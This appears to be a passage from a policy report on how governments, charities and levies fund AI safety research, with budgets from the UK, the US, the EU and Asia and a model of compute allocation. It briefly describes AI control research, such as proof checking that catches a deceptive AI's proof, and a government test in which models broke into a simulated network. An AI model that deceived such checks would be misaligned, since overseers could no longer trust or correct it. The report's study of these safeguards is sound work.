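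Outsiders can also compete for staff if they have the money. Resolution, a nonprofit that opened in June 2026 to do alignment research, pays well above academic salaries, although it doesn't match the shares that frontier companies offer.

Public bodies can be slow and vulnerable to political change. In fiscal 2025, the main drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) filled one of its four new reviewer posts for handling extra work, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The agency also laid off staff that year. A new government can cancel a research programme as easily as President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI.

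A legislature can reduce both problems by setting aside money for several years and letting scientists, not ministers, choose the projects. It can't remove them, because a later legislature can take the money back. Some caution is also worth the delay it causes, because an agency that gave away $160 million within six weeks, as one charity did in 2026, would have to explain to taxpayers how it had compared the alternatives.

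Public money may also replace what companies would have spent anyway. If a developer planned to pay £10 million for a test and the government pays instead, the public may gain a more credible result but not an additional one. Such replacement is most likely with tests before release, which developers already run, and least likely with research on effects after release, which they mostly neglect. A government can make its contribution depend on the company maintaining its own spending. In drug regulation, American law guards against the reverse, companies' fees replacing public money, by letting the FDA use those fees only if taxpayers' spending stays above a legal minimum.

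Finally, safety research can make models more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who race to build a new system and divide their spending between performance and safety. In some cases, a higher price for compute makes the outcome safer because developers reduce performance more than safety. Subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably help unless those developers care much more about safety than their rivals.

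This is a good argument against giving developers cheap compute and calling it safety funding. It is a much weaker argument against funding controlled trials, incident monitoring or user surveys, because developers learn little from them about building a stronger model.

### Taxpayers or developers?

General taxation suits research that benefits everyone, and no company can threaten to withhold the money. But it makes the public pay to check products that earn companies billions. A levy would move the cost to the developers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on AI companies' revenue, on tokens (the pieces of text that models process), on chips and on the electricity that data centres use, without recommending any one of them.

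Each of these taxes has a different drawback. A revenue tax misses a company that gives its model away. A token tax is hard to collect from someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A chip tax reaches both, but it also charges a university for the chips it needs to study AI, unless the law exempts researchers.

Even a 1% levy on the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 would raise $500 million.

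Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that legally requiring developers to insure themselves through a company they jointly owned would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. The developers would control that research, so it would not give regulators an independent source of evidence.

### How drug companies pay for their regulator

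American drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992. In fiscal 2026 an application that needs clinical data costs $4,682,003, and the company then pays $442,213 a year for each approved product, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*. The FDA spent $1.76 billion on drug reviews in fiscal 2025, which supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff, and fees covered 77% of that spending. The $1.76 billion equals about 3.5% of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026.

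The fees seem to have made reviews faster. BIO (2026), the lobby group for American biotechnology companies, says the United States has largely eliminated its "drug lag" and is now routinely among the first countries to approve new medicines. American Action Forum's *Primer* also reports shorter and more predictable reviews. The fee payers wanted faster reviews, but the added speed doesn't show that the reviews remained equally careful.

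Several rules protect the FDA's independence. It pools the fees, so a company does not pay for the review of its own drug. It aims to collect 80% of the fee money from annual product fees and 20% from application fees, so its income depends less on new applications. Taxpayers had to contribute at least $288 million to drug reviews in fiscal 2025 and contributed $399 million. The law also spares many applicants who might struggle to pay. By the FDA's count, about 43% of applications carried no fee that year, mostly because they were for rare diseases or came from small businesses.

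The weak point is that the FDA has to negotiate the fees with the companies it regulates. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency and the industry agree on amounts and performance goals. At one such meeting in February, industry representatives, including people from Vertex, Eli Lilly and Bayer, learned that fees had paid part of the severance for staff laid off in 2025 (FDA, 2026). A later FDA record shows that they then asked for tighter controls on how the agency spends the money. If Congress does not renew the law by September 30, 2027, the FDA will lose its power to collect the fees.

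Dependence on fees also tends to grow. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) show that the agency's fee income rose by about 32% between fiscal 2021 and 2026, while its taxpayer funding rose by about 4%. Fees now make up slightly more than half of its budget.

An AI regulator with the same arrangement would be in a weaker position because far fewer companies would pay it. The FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 products in fiscal 2025. Perhaps ten companies build frontier models, so a threat by one of them to leave the country could endanger a large part of the regulator's budget. A permanent levy at a rate fixed by law would avoid the need to bargain every five years.

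The fees that drug companies pay regulators mostly fund the review of evidence the companies have produced. They are a good model for funding a body that tests AI models before release, but a poor one for funding research on how chatbots affect schoolchildren, because no company has to submit that research to anyone.

### Required shares of company budgets

A government could instead require developers to spend more on safety themselves. The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety. It also suggested that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets a set standard if anyone develops it.

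The one-third share is a judgment about priorities, not a calculation. Other proposed shares have no firmer basis. The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) bases its 25% on an analogy with the cost of safety in nuclear plants.

Actual shares appear to be much lower. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligent AI over four years.

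A required share could raise safety spending quickly without a new tax. But the companies would still choose the questions and hold the results, so it would not give a regulator the independent sources it needs. They would also have a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety. Anthropic's 6% already relies on best-effort labels, and the company says it plans its compute as a whole, not by individual task. A government could partly address these problems by requiring developers to give some of the compute to outside researchers selected by a public body.

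### Who gives up the compute?

Gan's paper models what happens when a developer moves more compute into safety research. It follows one company through a dangerous 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. More compute for safety has to come from capability research or customers.

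At any moment, the monthly risk of catastrophe is

λ = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the monthly risk from having a model at the current level of capability, *k* is the risk from each step to a higher level, and *v* is the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves every later risk. If these monthly risks add up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

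Safety knowledge grows with compute, but with diminishing returns. At the starting share, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when the company studies models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

If the compute comes from serving customers, AI advances on schedule but customers receive less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level and customers wait longer for better models. Halving the research share would extend the 18 months by only about four months, because the company's stock of chips keeps growing.

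A regulator in the model looks for the safest allocation under two limits. Customers can lose services worth at most about two months of normal use, and no advance can arrive more than a year late.

| Allocation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change (5% for safety throughout) | 75% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout, taken from customers | 57.7% |
| More for safety early and less later, taken from customers | 51.0% |
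| As above, but also taken from capability research | 50.1% |

The last row applies if customers can't use the compute freed when capability research ends. Timing matters a lot because early knowledge reduces every later risk. Early on, the company also has fewer chips and weaker models, so customers lose less when it diverts compute from them.

Whether capability research should also give up compute depends mainly on what would happen to its chips afterwards. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute at the end of the period, slowing capability research would harm them more than taking compute from them now. Slowing research does less harm if customers could use less than that, or if research uses more than 64% of compute to begin with. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers,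 so Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for research alone could be below 64%.

The probabilities in the table depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works. If the starting risk is 25%, the best schedule paid for by customers reduces it to about 14%, and the threshold stays the same. However, the threshold depends heavily on how much customers value additional service, which nobody knows well. The model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If it doesn't, one of Gan's fixed allocations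 leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

In Gan's model, which bears on the objection that safety research can advance capabilities, a regulator gains more from knowing whether this happens than from knowing whether the research is unusually weak. If safety work also brings better models sooner, customers lose less, so the regulator can require more of it. An auditor would therefore need to check both how much compute a company labels as safety and what the work achieves.

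### Philanthropy

In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much compute it needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant is the charity's largest for AI safety so far, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. By comparison, the Alignment Project had raised £27 million when it announced its first grants. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports this figure. AISI set up the fund with other governments, charities and companies.

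Such speed and size are valuable when models change every few months. But Resolution has only one funder, although it hopes to find others once it has results. A nonprofit with several donors is less exposed if one changes its priorities. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes such an arrangement at another safety research organisation.

Charities also have no duty to cover the subjects that matter to the public. Resolution's researchers work on how to align superintelligent AI, which may be the most important problem in the field. A parent who wants to know whether a chatbot harms a child's reading will learn little from their work, and Coefficient Giving isn't accountable to that parent.

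Resolution expects much more money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors could pay for research on a scale few governments have considered, but they could lose money if the findings delayed a product. Anthropic already wants its outside evaluators to own none of its shares, and researchers could reasonably ask the same of a donor.

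## What have national governments funded?

Governments spend much more on developing and using AI than on studying its benefits and harms. The United Kingdom has an unusually large government testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion for the government's AI plan, and AISI got 12% of it, based on figures in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

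Governments can pay their own staff to test AI models, pay outside researchers to study safety, buy computing time for academics, or support AI research and companies in general. Only testing and safety grants reliably produce safety evidence. An academic given free computing time, for example, may use it to check a chatbot's medical advice or to design a battery.

Official announcements often add all of this together. In October 2026 the British government announced a package worth around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). A few days later, after the full budget, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms". Little of this was for studying AI, as the main items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) show.

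| Item | Amount | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | AI tools and medicines against disease threats |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing and research by government staff |
| Centre for finding software weaknesses | £70 million | Cyber defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investment in British AI companies |
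| Work on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year | Evidence for employment policy |

AISI's share is a fifth of the £600 million. Most of the rest goes toward using AI for defence or helping companies grow. These may be good uses of public money, but a project such as developing a vaccine with AI doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead their users. The funding for research on jobs does produce evidence about AI's effects, but it is the smallest item in the table.

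### The AI Security Institute's budget

The £240 million that AISI received in the 2025 spending review cut its annual funding by 9%, before inflation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute, published a yearly breakdown that October. It gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". It also called its figures a guide, because it may move money between years or away from programmes that perform poorly.

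The additional £120 million from October 2026 is therefore the more important decision. If the government spreads it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. HM Treasury did not specify a period for the money, so the yearly increase could be smaller.

At Reuters' exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million, which is about what OpenAI has committed to compute for every 14 hours of 2026. AISI doesn't need to match this spending, but it must recruit from the same small group of engineers. It has hired more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

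Narayan, the British minister for AI, compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The government then appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts, but the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas AISI needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release.

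### What the institute's cyber test found

AISI's work on hacking shows what a government can find out with its own testers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helps organisations defend themselves against hackers.

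The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of only about 80% could still fairly easily succeed 12 times in a row. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to explain by luck, and it shows how quickly this ability is growing.

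AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. The simulation had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company with an alert security team would probably be harder to break into, but nobody knows by how much.

The test was useful even with these limits, because AISI doesn't sell the models and its result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

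A university would have struggled to produce this evidence. It would have needed versions of the models without safeguards, a realistic network that no developer had seen, and advice from people who investigate real attacks. It would also have needed to report within weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November, which would have been too soon for a team that first had to apply for a grant.

So far, AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models, which would show whether OpenAI's results are unusual.

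### British grants for safety research

AISI also pays outside researchers. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants.

That £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project, as do several charities and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. AISI's staff and outside reviewers assessed the proposals, so OpenAI's contribution didn't give it control over individual studies. But a funder that wants further contributions from a developer has some reason to avoid offending it.

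More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before the final decision. About one application in 13 succeeded. The average grant was around £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more. Some of those projects may not have deserved funding, but the number of applicants suggests that a lack of money limits this field more than a lack of people who want to work in it.

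The three projects that AISI chose to describe are all about building or controlling future systems. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control, and what it should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are developing a training method whose results are easier to predict. This research may matter a great deal if it succeeds, but it won't show how today's chatbots affect their users.

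The project's future is uncertain. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round of grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and AISI said the round would open that summer. AISI later told researchers in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had kept a team together for the second round would have had to find other money. This public programme was therefore unpredictable, which is also a common criticism of philanthropy.

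AISI's smaller programmes deal more directly with present-day risks. In May 2024, the UK government offered up to £8.5 million for research on how society can withstand the risks of AI (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). AISI later announced 20 seed grants from this programme for work on systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport (*Strengthening AI resilience*). Each was worth up to £200,000, so they total at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million originally offered.

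The institute's Challenge Fund also pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Academics and nonprofits in any country can apply, and AISI asks for research that would not happen without the grant. This condition is meant to stop public money from replacing other funding, though a reviewer can't easily check what an applicant would otherwise have done. Grant holders must also report their progress and meet regularly with AISI, which is reasonable but takes some of a small team's time.

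A £200,000 grant is enough for a modest experiment. At the rental prices given earlier, the whole grant would rent 16 H100 chips, enough to run a very large open-weight model, for between seven months and a little over a year, with nothing left for salaries.

### ARIA's attempt to prove that systems are safe

A separate government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds ambitious research that may well fail. It is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to replace testing with mathematical proof, because testing can only sample what a system might do.

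The method has four parts. Suppose an electricity company wants AI to run part of its grid. Engineers first write a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid responds when demand rises or a power line fails. They then write a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system designs a controller and supplies a proof certificate, an argument that the controller will stay within the limit. Finally, a simple program checks the proof. The engineers don't have to trust the AI, because a deceptive or mistaken proof would fail the check.

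The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the engineers forgot that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, the controller could satisfy the proof and still cause a blackout. The method is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can adequately describe a frightened teenager mathematically or precisely define a harmful conversation.

Many of the teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* work at universities, including Oxford, York, Bristol and Birmingham. Several are developing the mathematical language for writing world models and specifications. The programme's stated goal is now to use large numbers of AI agents to verify critical computer systems and the machinery they control, and it is accepting proposals on cybersecurity. The programme is publicly funded safety research, but it produces little evidence about the language models that companies sell today.

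### British compute and university laboratories

The UK spends more on computers for researchers than on safety grants. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030. UKRI lists responsible and trustworthy AI as one of six priorities, alongside goals such as economic growth and skills, but hasn't said how much each will receive. Its strategy also includes up to £250 million for cloud computing through the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers access to powerful chips.

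At the prices used earlier, £250 million would rent enough H100 time for between a quarter and just over half of Grok 4's training run, or for hundreds of academic studies of existing models.

UKRI notes that the government had already announced the £250 million in July 2025. The government had also already announced £137 million for scientific discovery with AI in November 2025 and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge in January 2026. Counting these sums twice would overstate British spending by £423 million.

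Funding for the national supercomputer could also be counted twice. In 2025 the government pledged up to £750 million for a machine at the University of Edinburgh, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms* lists £750 million for a national AI supercomputer in the government's plan for AI hardware. These are probably two announcements of the same money.

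In June 2026, laboratories at Oxford and University College London (UCL) received £60 million for AI research, the same as a year of AISI's original budget. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, presents this as a more grassroots approach by a country that can't match large technology companies' cash and compute. Because that rationale is about competing in AI, the £60 million should count as general AI research funding rather than safety funding, although the laboratories may also produce safety evidence.

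### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab is the hardest British programme to classify. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Some of these threats may come from people who use AI to design pathogens, so the lab could reduce a serious risk from AI. But its initial work uses AI models rather than testing them.

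The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes up to £300 million of support, of which only £100 million is government money. OpenAI is providing £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

Credits are worth less than cash because the lab can spend them only on the company's own services, at prices the company sets. Hypothetically, if the company spends £30 to answer questions that it sells for £100, its £100 million of credits would cost it £30 million to provide. If the lab would otherwise have spent only £20 million on the company's models, the credits would save the lab £20 million, and it couldn't use the remaining £80 million for staff, such as a virologist.

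The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes charities will also contribute. This should protect its daily work from ministers and companies. But if the lab found that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models made it easier to create a dangerous virus, it would have to criticise a company its research depended on. AISI would be better placed to investigate that risk.

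### A small testing centre in the United States

Congress gave AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of AISI's £60 million. The center, called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and standards.

No law requires the center to exist, so a president could close it. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would make the center permanent and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

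The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher budget but didn't want an argument over the figure to endanger the bill.

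Authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount on the center, but only a separate spending law can provide the money. A future Congress could make the center permanent and still leave it with $10 million.

### American compute for academics

The largest American programme for sharing AI resources with academics is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply for computing time, data or models, which government agencies and companies supply. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners.

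In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center that will turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center will coordinate suppliers, run a single website for users, and provide training and technical support (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

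These services are useful, especially for researchers at colleges without their own specialists. But the $35 million pays mainly for coordination, and other budgets have to supply most of the computing power. Even if the center spent its entire $7 million a year renting H100s, it could keep only about 270 to 530 running, roughly as many as in a large university cluster.

The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. NSF and the San Diego Supercomputer Center don't report how many of them studied safety, although the programme's goals include AI interpretability, security and trust. As a rough guess, about 75 of the 900 would be working on safety if it were as common among them as among recent papers at the leading machine learning conferences, and about 18 if it were only as common as in AI research as a whole. The lower figure may be closer, because many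 NAIRR users apply AI to subjects such as medicine and materials science.

Access is also likely to be uneven. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of NSF's national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A national service can reduce the advantage of rich companies over universities while doing little for poorer universities.

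In June the House committee voted 29–0 to put NAIRR into law as well. Obernolte said he feared that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies. His concern is the older one about who can take part in research. Putting NAIRR into law doesn't ensure that anyone will use it to check the companies' models.

NSF has also announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will bring together universities, state and local governments, companies and charities. NSF says the hubs are meant to expand access to computing and data for scientific discovery across disciplines. A regional hub could help a psychologist test a companion chatbot, but the programme doesn't set aside money for this kind of work.

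### Grants and the 2027 budget

Ordinary research grants have become harder to get in the United States. NSF's total funding was steady in fiscal 2025, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer interpret this as a shift toward fewer and larger projects. Such a shift may hurt small teams with unusual ideas about language models, even when politicians are enthusiastic about AI.

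Some of the larger programs also favor universities that already have partners and administrative staff. In March 2026, for example, the Department of Energy offered $293 million to speed up science with AI and set the first deadline about six weeks later. The program is worth more than 29 times the 2026 budget of the government's testing center.

The Senate's proposals for fiscal 2027 treat AI similarly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a way to "enhance American competitiveness", alongside quantum information science and weather research. The bill totals about $81 billion, but it also covers NASA, the Department of Justice and the census, so the total doesn't measure spending on AI safety. The $20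 million a year that Obernolte's bill would give the testing center is about 0.025% of the Senate committee's total.

### Canada, the EU and Asia

Canada's 2024 federal budget included C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute, and 40 times as much, C$2 billion, for computing power and the companies and researchers who need it. The institute works with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and both have contributed to Britain's Alignment Project.

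The European Union's main investment in evidence about frontier models is the staff of its AI Office, 40 of whom worked on safety in 2026. In 2025 the European Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation. This work is for a regulator, so it should lead fairly directly to decisions. The budget is tiny compared with the EU's plans for building AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, which it hoped to finance partly with private money.

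In February 2025, Chinese institutions instead introduced the AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities, think tanks and state research bodies. Its members have their own budgets, so its cost is not directly comparable with AISI's. The state also has close ties to many of the companies and universities involved, which makes independence from developers harder to judge.

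Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside an existing government information technology agency, with help from several ministries. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government had founded in 2022 with S$50 million. Using an existing organisation is quick and saves money, but makes it hard to tell how much a country spends on AI safety. Singapore's S$50 million, for example, was for research on digital trust in general.

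### Programmes compared

The table lists testing first, then safety grants, academic compute and general AI programmes. Adding up the column would count some money twice, because AISI pays for some of its grants from its own budget.

| Programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Government testing and research | Government employs the testers, but developers must agree to early access |
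| AISI, additional money | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Government testing and research | As above |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Government testing and standards | Public budget |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years, announced 2024 | Safety research and testing | Public budget |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | First round, 2025–26 | Safety grants | Developers pay part; AISI and reviewers assess projects |
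| Systemic safety grants (UK) | Up to £8.5 million | Announced 2024 | Safety grants | Public offer; independent research |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Multi-year programme | Safety grants for mathematical proof | Public agency runs it |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Up to £250 million | Announced July 2025 | Academic compute | Depends on each research project |
| NAIRR Operations Center (US) | $35 million | Five years from 2026 | Coordination of academic compute | Companies supply some resources |
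| Regional hubs (US) | $100 million | Announced August 2026 | Academic compute | Companies may be partners |
| Oxford and UCL laboratories (UK) | £60 million | Announced June 2026 | General AI research | University laboratories |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | £100 million in public money, plus up to £200 million in company support | Announced October 2026 | Use of AI against biological threats | Independent nonprofit, but relies partly on OpenAI and Anthropic |

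British commitments to testing come to £360 million if the government delivers both of AISI's allocations in full. The three grant programmes in the table add up to at most £94.5 million, some of it from companies and charities. The American figure for testing, $10 million, covers only one year. Four years at that rate would come to $40 million, compared with about $320 million for AISI's original four-year settlement.

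### Results so far

Government testing has produced the clearest results. Besides the cyber test, AISI has measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability in a closed model becomes available to anyone with enough chips to run an open-weight one.

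AISI also helped produce a study of political persuasion in *Science*, in which almost 77,000 people talked with language models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Few university teams could have paid for an experiment of that size, and a company would have had little commercial reason to publish the result.

The Alignment Project is too new to judge. Its first researchers received their grants in 2026, and if their work takes 18 months, as a typical university study does, most of their papers will appear in 2027 or later. The AI Biosecurity Lab and the American regional hubs are newer still. ARIA has funded Safeguarded AI for longer, and some of its mathematical projects have closed, but its success will depend on whether an engineer can use the method on a working system.

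The published results for academic compute are mostly counts of users. NSF can show that NAIRR reached about 900 teams and educators in all 50 states, but not how many faults they found in language models or whether a company or regulator acted on those findings. It could partly answer these questions cheaply by sorting the pilot's roughly 800 research projects by subject and following up on those about safety.

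## What could countries fund together?

Governments already review published evidence together and run some small joint tests, but they have not built any of the joint AI laboratories that researchers have proposed since 2023. How far they can cooperate depends largely on how much they trust each other with the results. Reviews use mostly public material, so rivals such as China and European countries can take part. Research on how a model could break into a power company's network needs secrecy, so few governments would want to do it with a rival.

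### Reasons to pool money, and reasons not to

A good study of a chatbot can inform every country that uses the chatbot, so governments that share the cost avoid paying for the same work several times. Sharing also makes expensive equipment affordable, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives as one argument for a joint project. According to the same paper, people would probably regard an international project as more legitimate than one run by a large company or a single country, especially if democratic governments from every region belong to it.

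Joint research can also be more credible to rivals, because it is harder for officials to dismiss a test that their own scientists helped design. Without that involvement, a Chinese official might dismiss a British finding that a Chinese model is dangerous, and an American official might do the same with a Chinese finding about an American model.

The usual objection to joint funding is free riding. Suppose a test costs €10 million and is worth €3 million to each of ten countries. If they all pay €1 million, each gains €2 million. But a country that pays nothing while the others go ahead gains the full €3 million, so each has a reason to drop out. The test is still worthwhile for those who pay if there are at least four of them, because each then pays at most €2.5 million. A small group can therefore start without waiting for everyone, although this is much harder with a laboratory that costs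 billions.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread technology with dangerous uses and give leading companies a reason to do less safety research of their own. The paper recommends restricting membership, protecting information and giving company researchers joint appointments. However, restricting membership makes the research less credible to the rivals a government most wants to convince, because they are the ones it would exclude.

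International bodies also tend to be slow. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 but did not appoint the members until February 2026.

### Reviewing the evidence

The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, including China, each nominated someone to an advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The panel gave technical feedback and did not have to endorse any policy. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and the writers had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues.

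The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the report's secretariat sits in the AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Britain therefore pays most of the running costs of a review that other countries also get. They are free riding, but Britain presumably thinks the report is worth the money anyway. However, a future British government could stop paying.

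The latest edition came out in February 2026. Because AI changes a lot in a year, two shorter updates had come out in October and November 2025. *Time* reported that the United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political mandate. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and other organisations, and serve until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They serve in a personal capacity and have a scientific rather than regulatory role (UN News, 2026). The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with support from the UN Secretariat, and must publish a report every year.

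The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). Russia, China and European countries voted in favour. The United States, which has the most important AI companies, voted against, as did Paraguay.

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on building countries' AI capacity on November 22. The brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models often perform worse and can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

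A minister can use either review to learn, at little cost, which claims have good evidence behind them, but neither review can supply a result that nobody has published. A panel that reads a developer's test results hasn't repeated the test, so Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, went too far when, on the release of the panel's first report, he described the realities in it as "independently verified" (United Nations).

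### Testing models together

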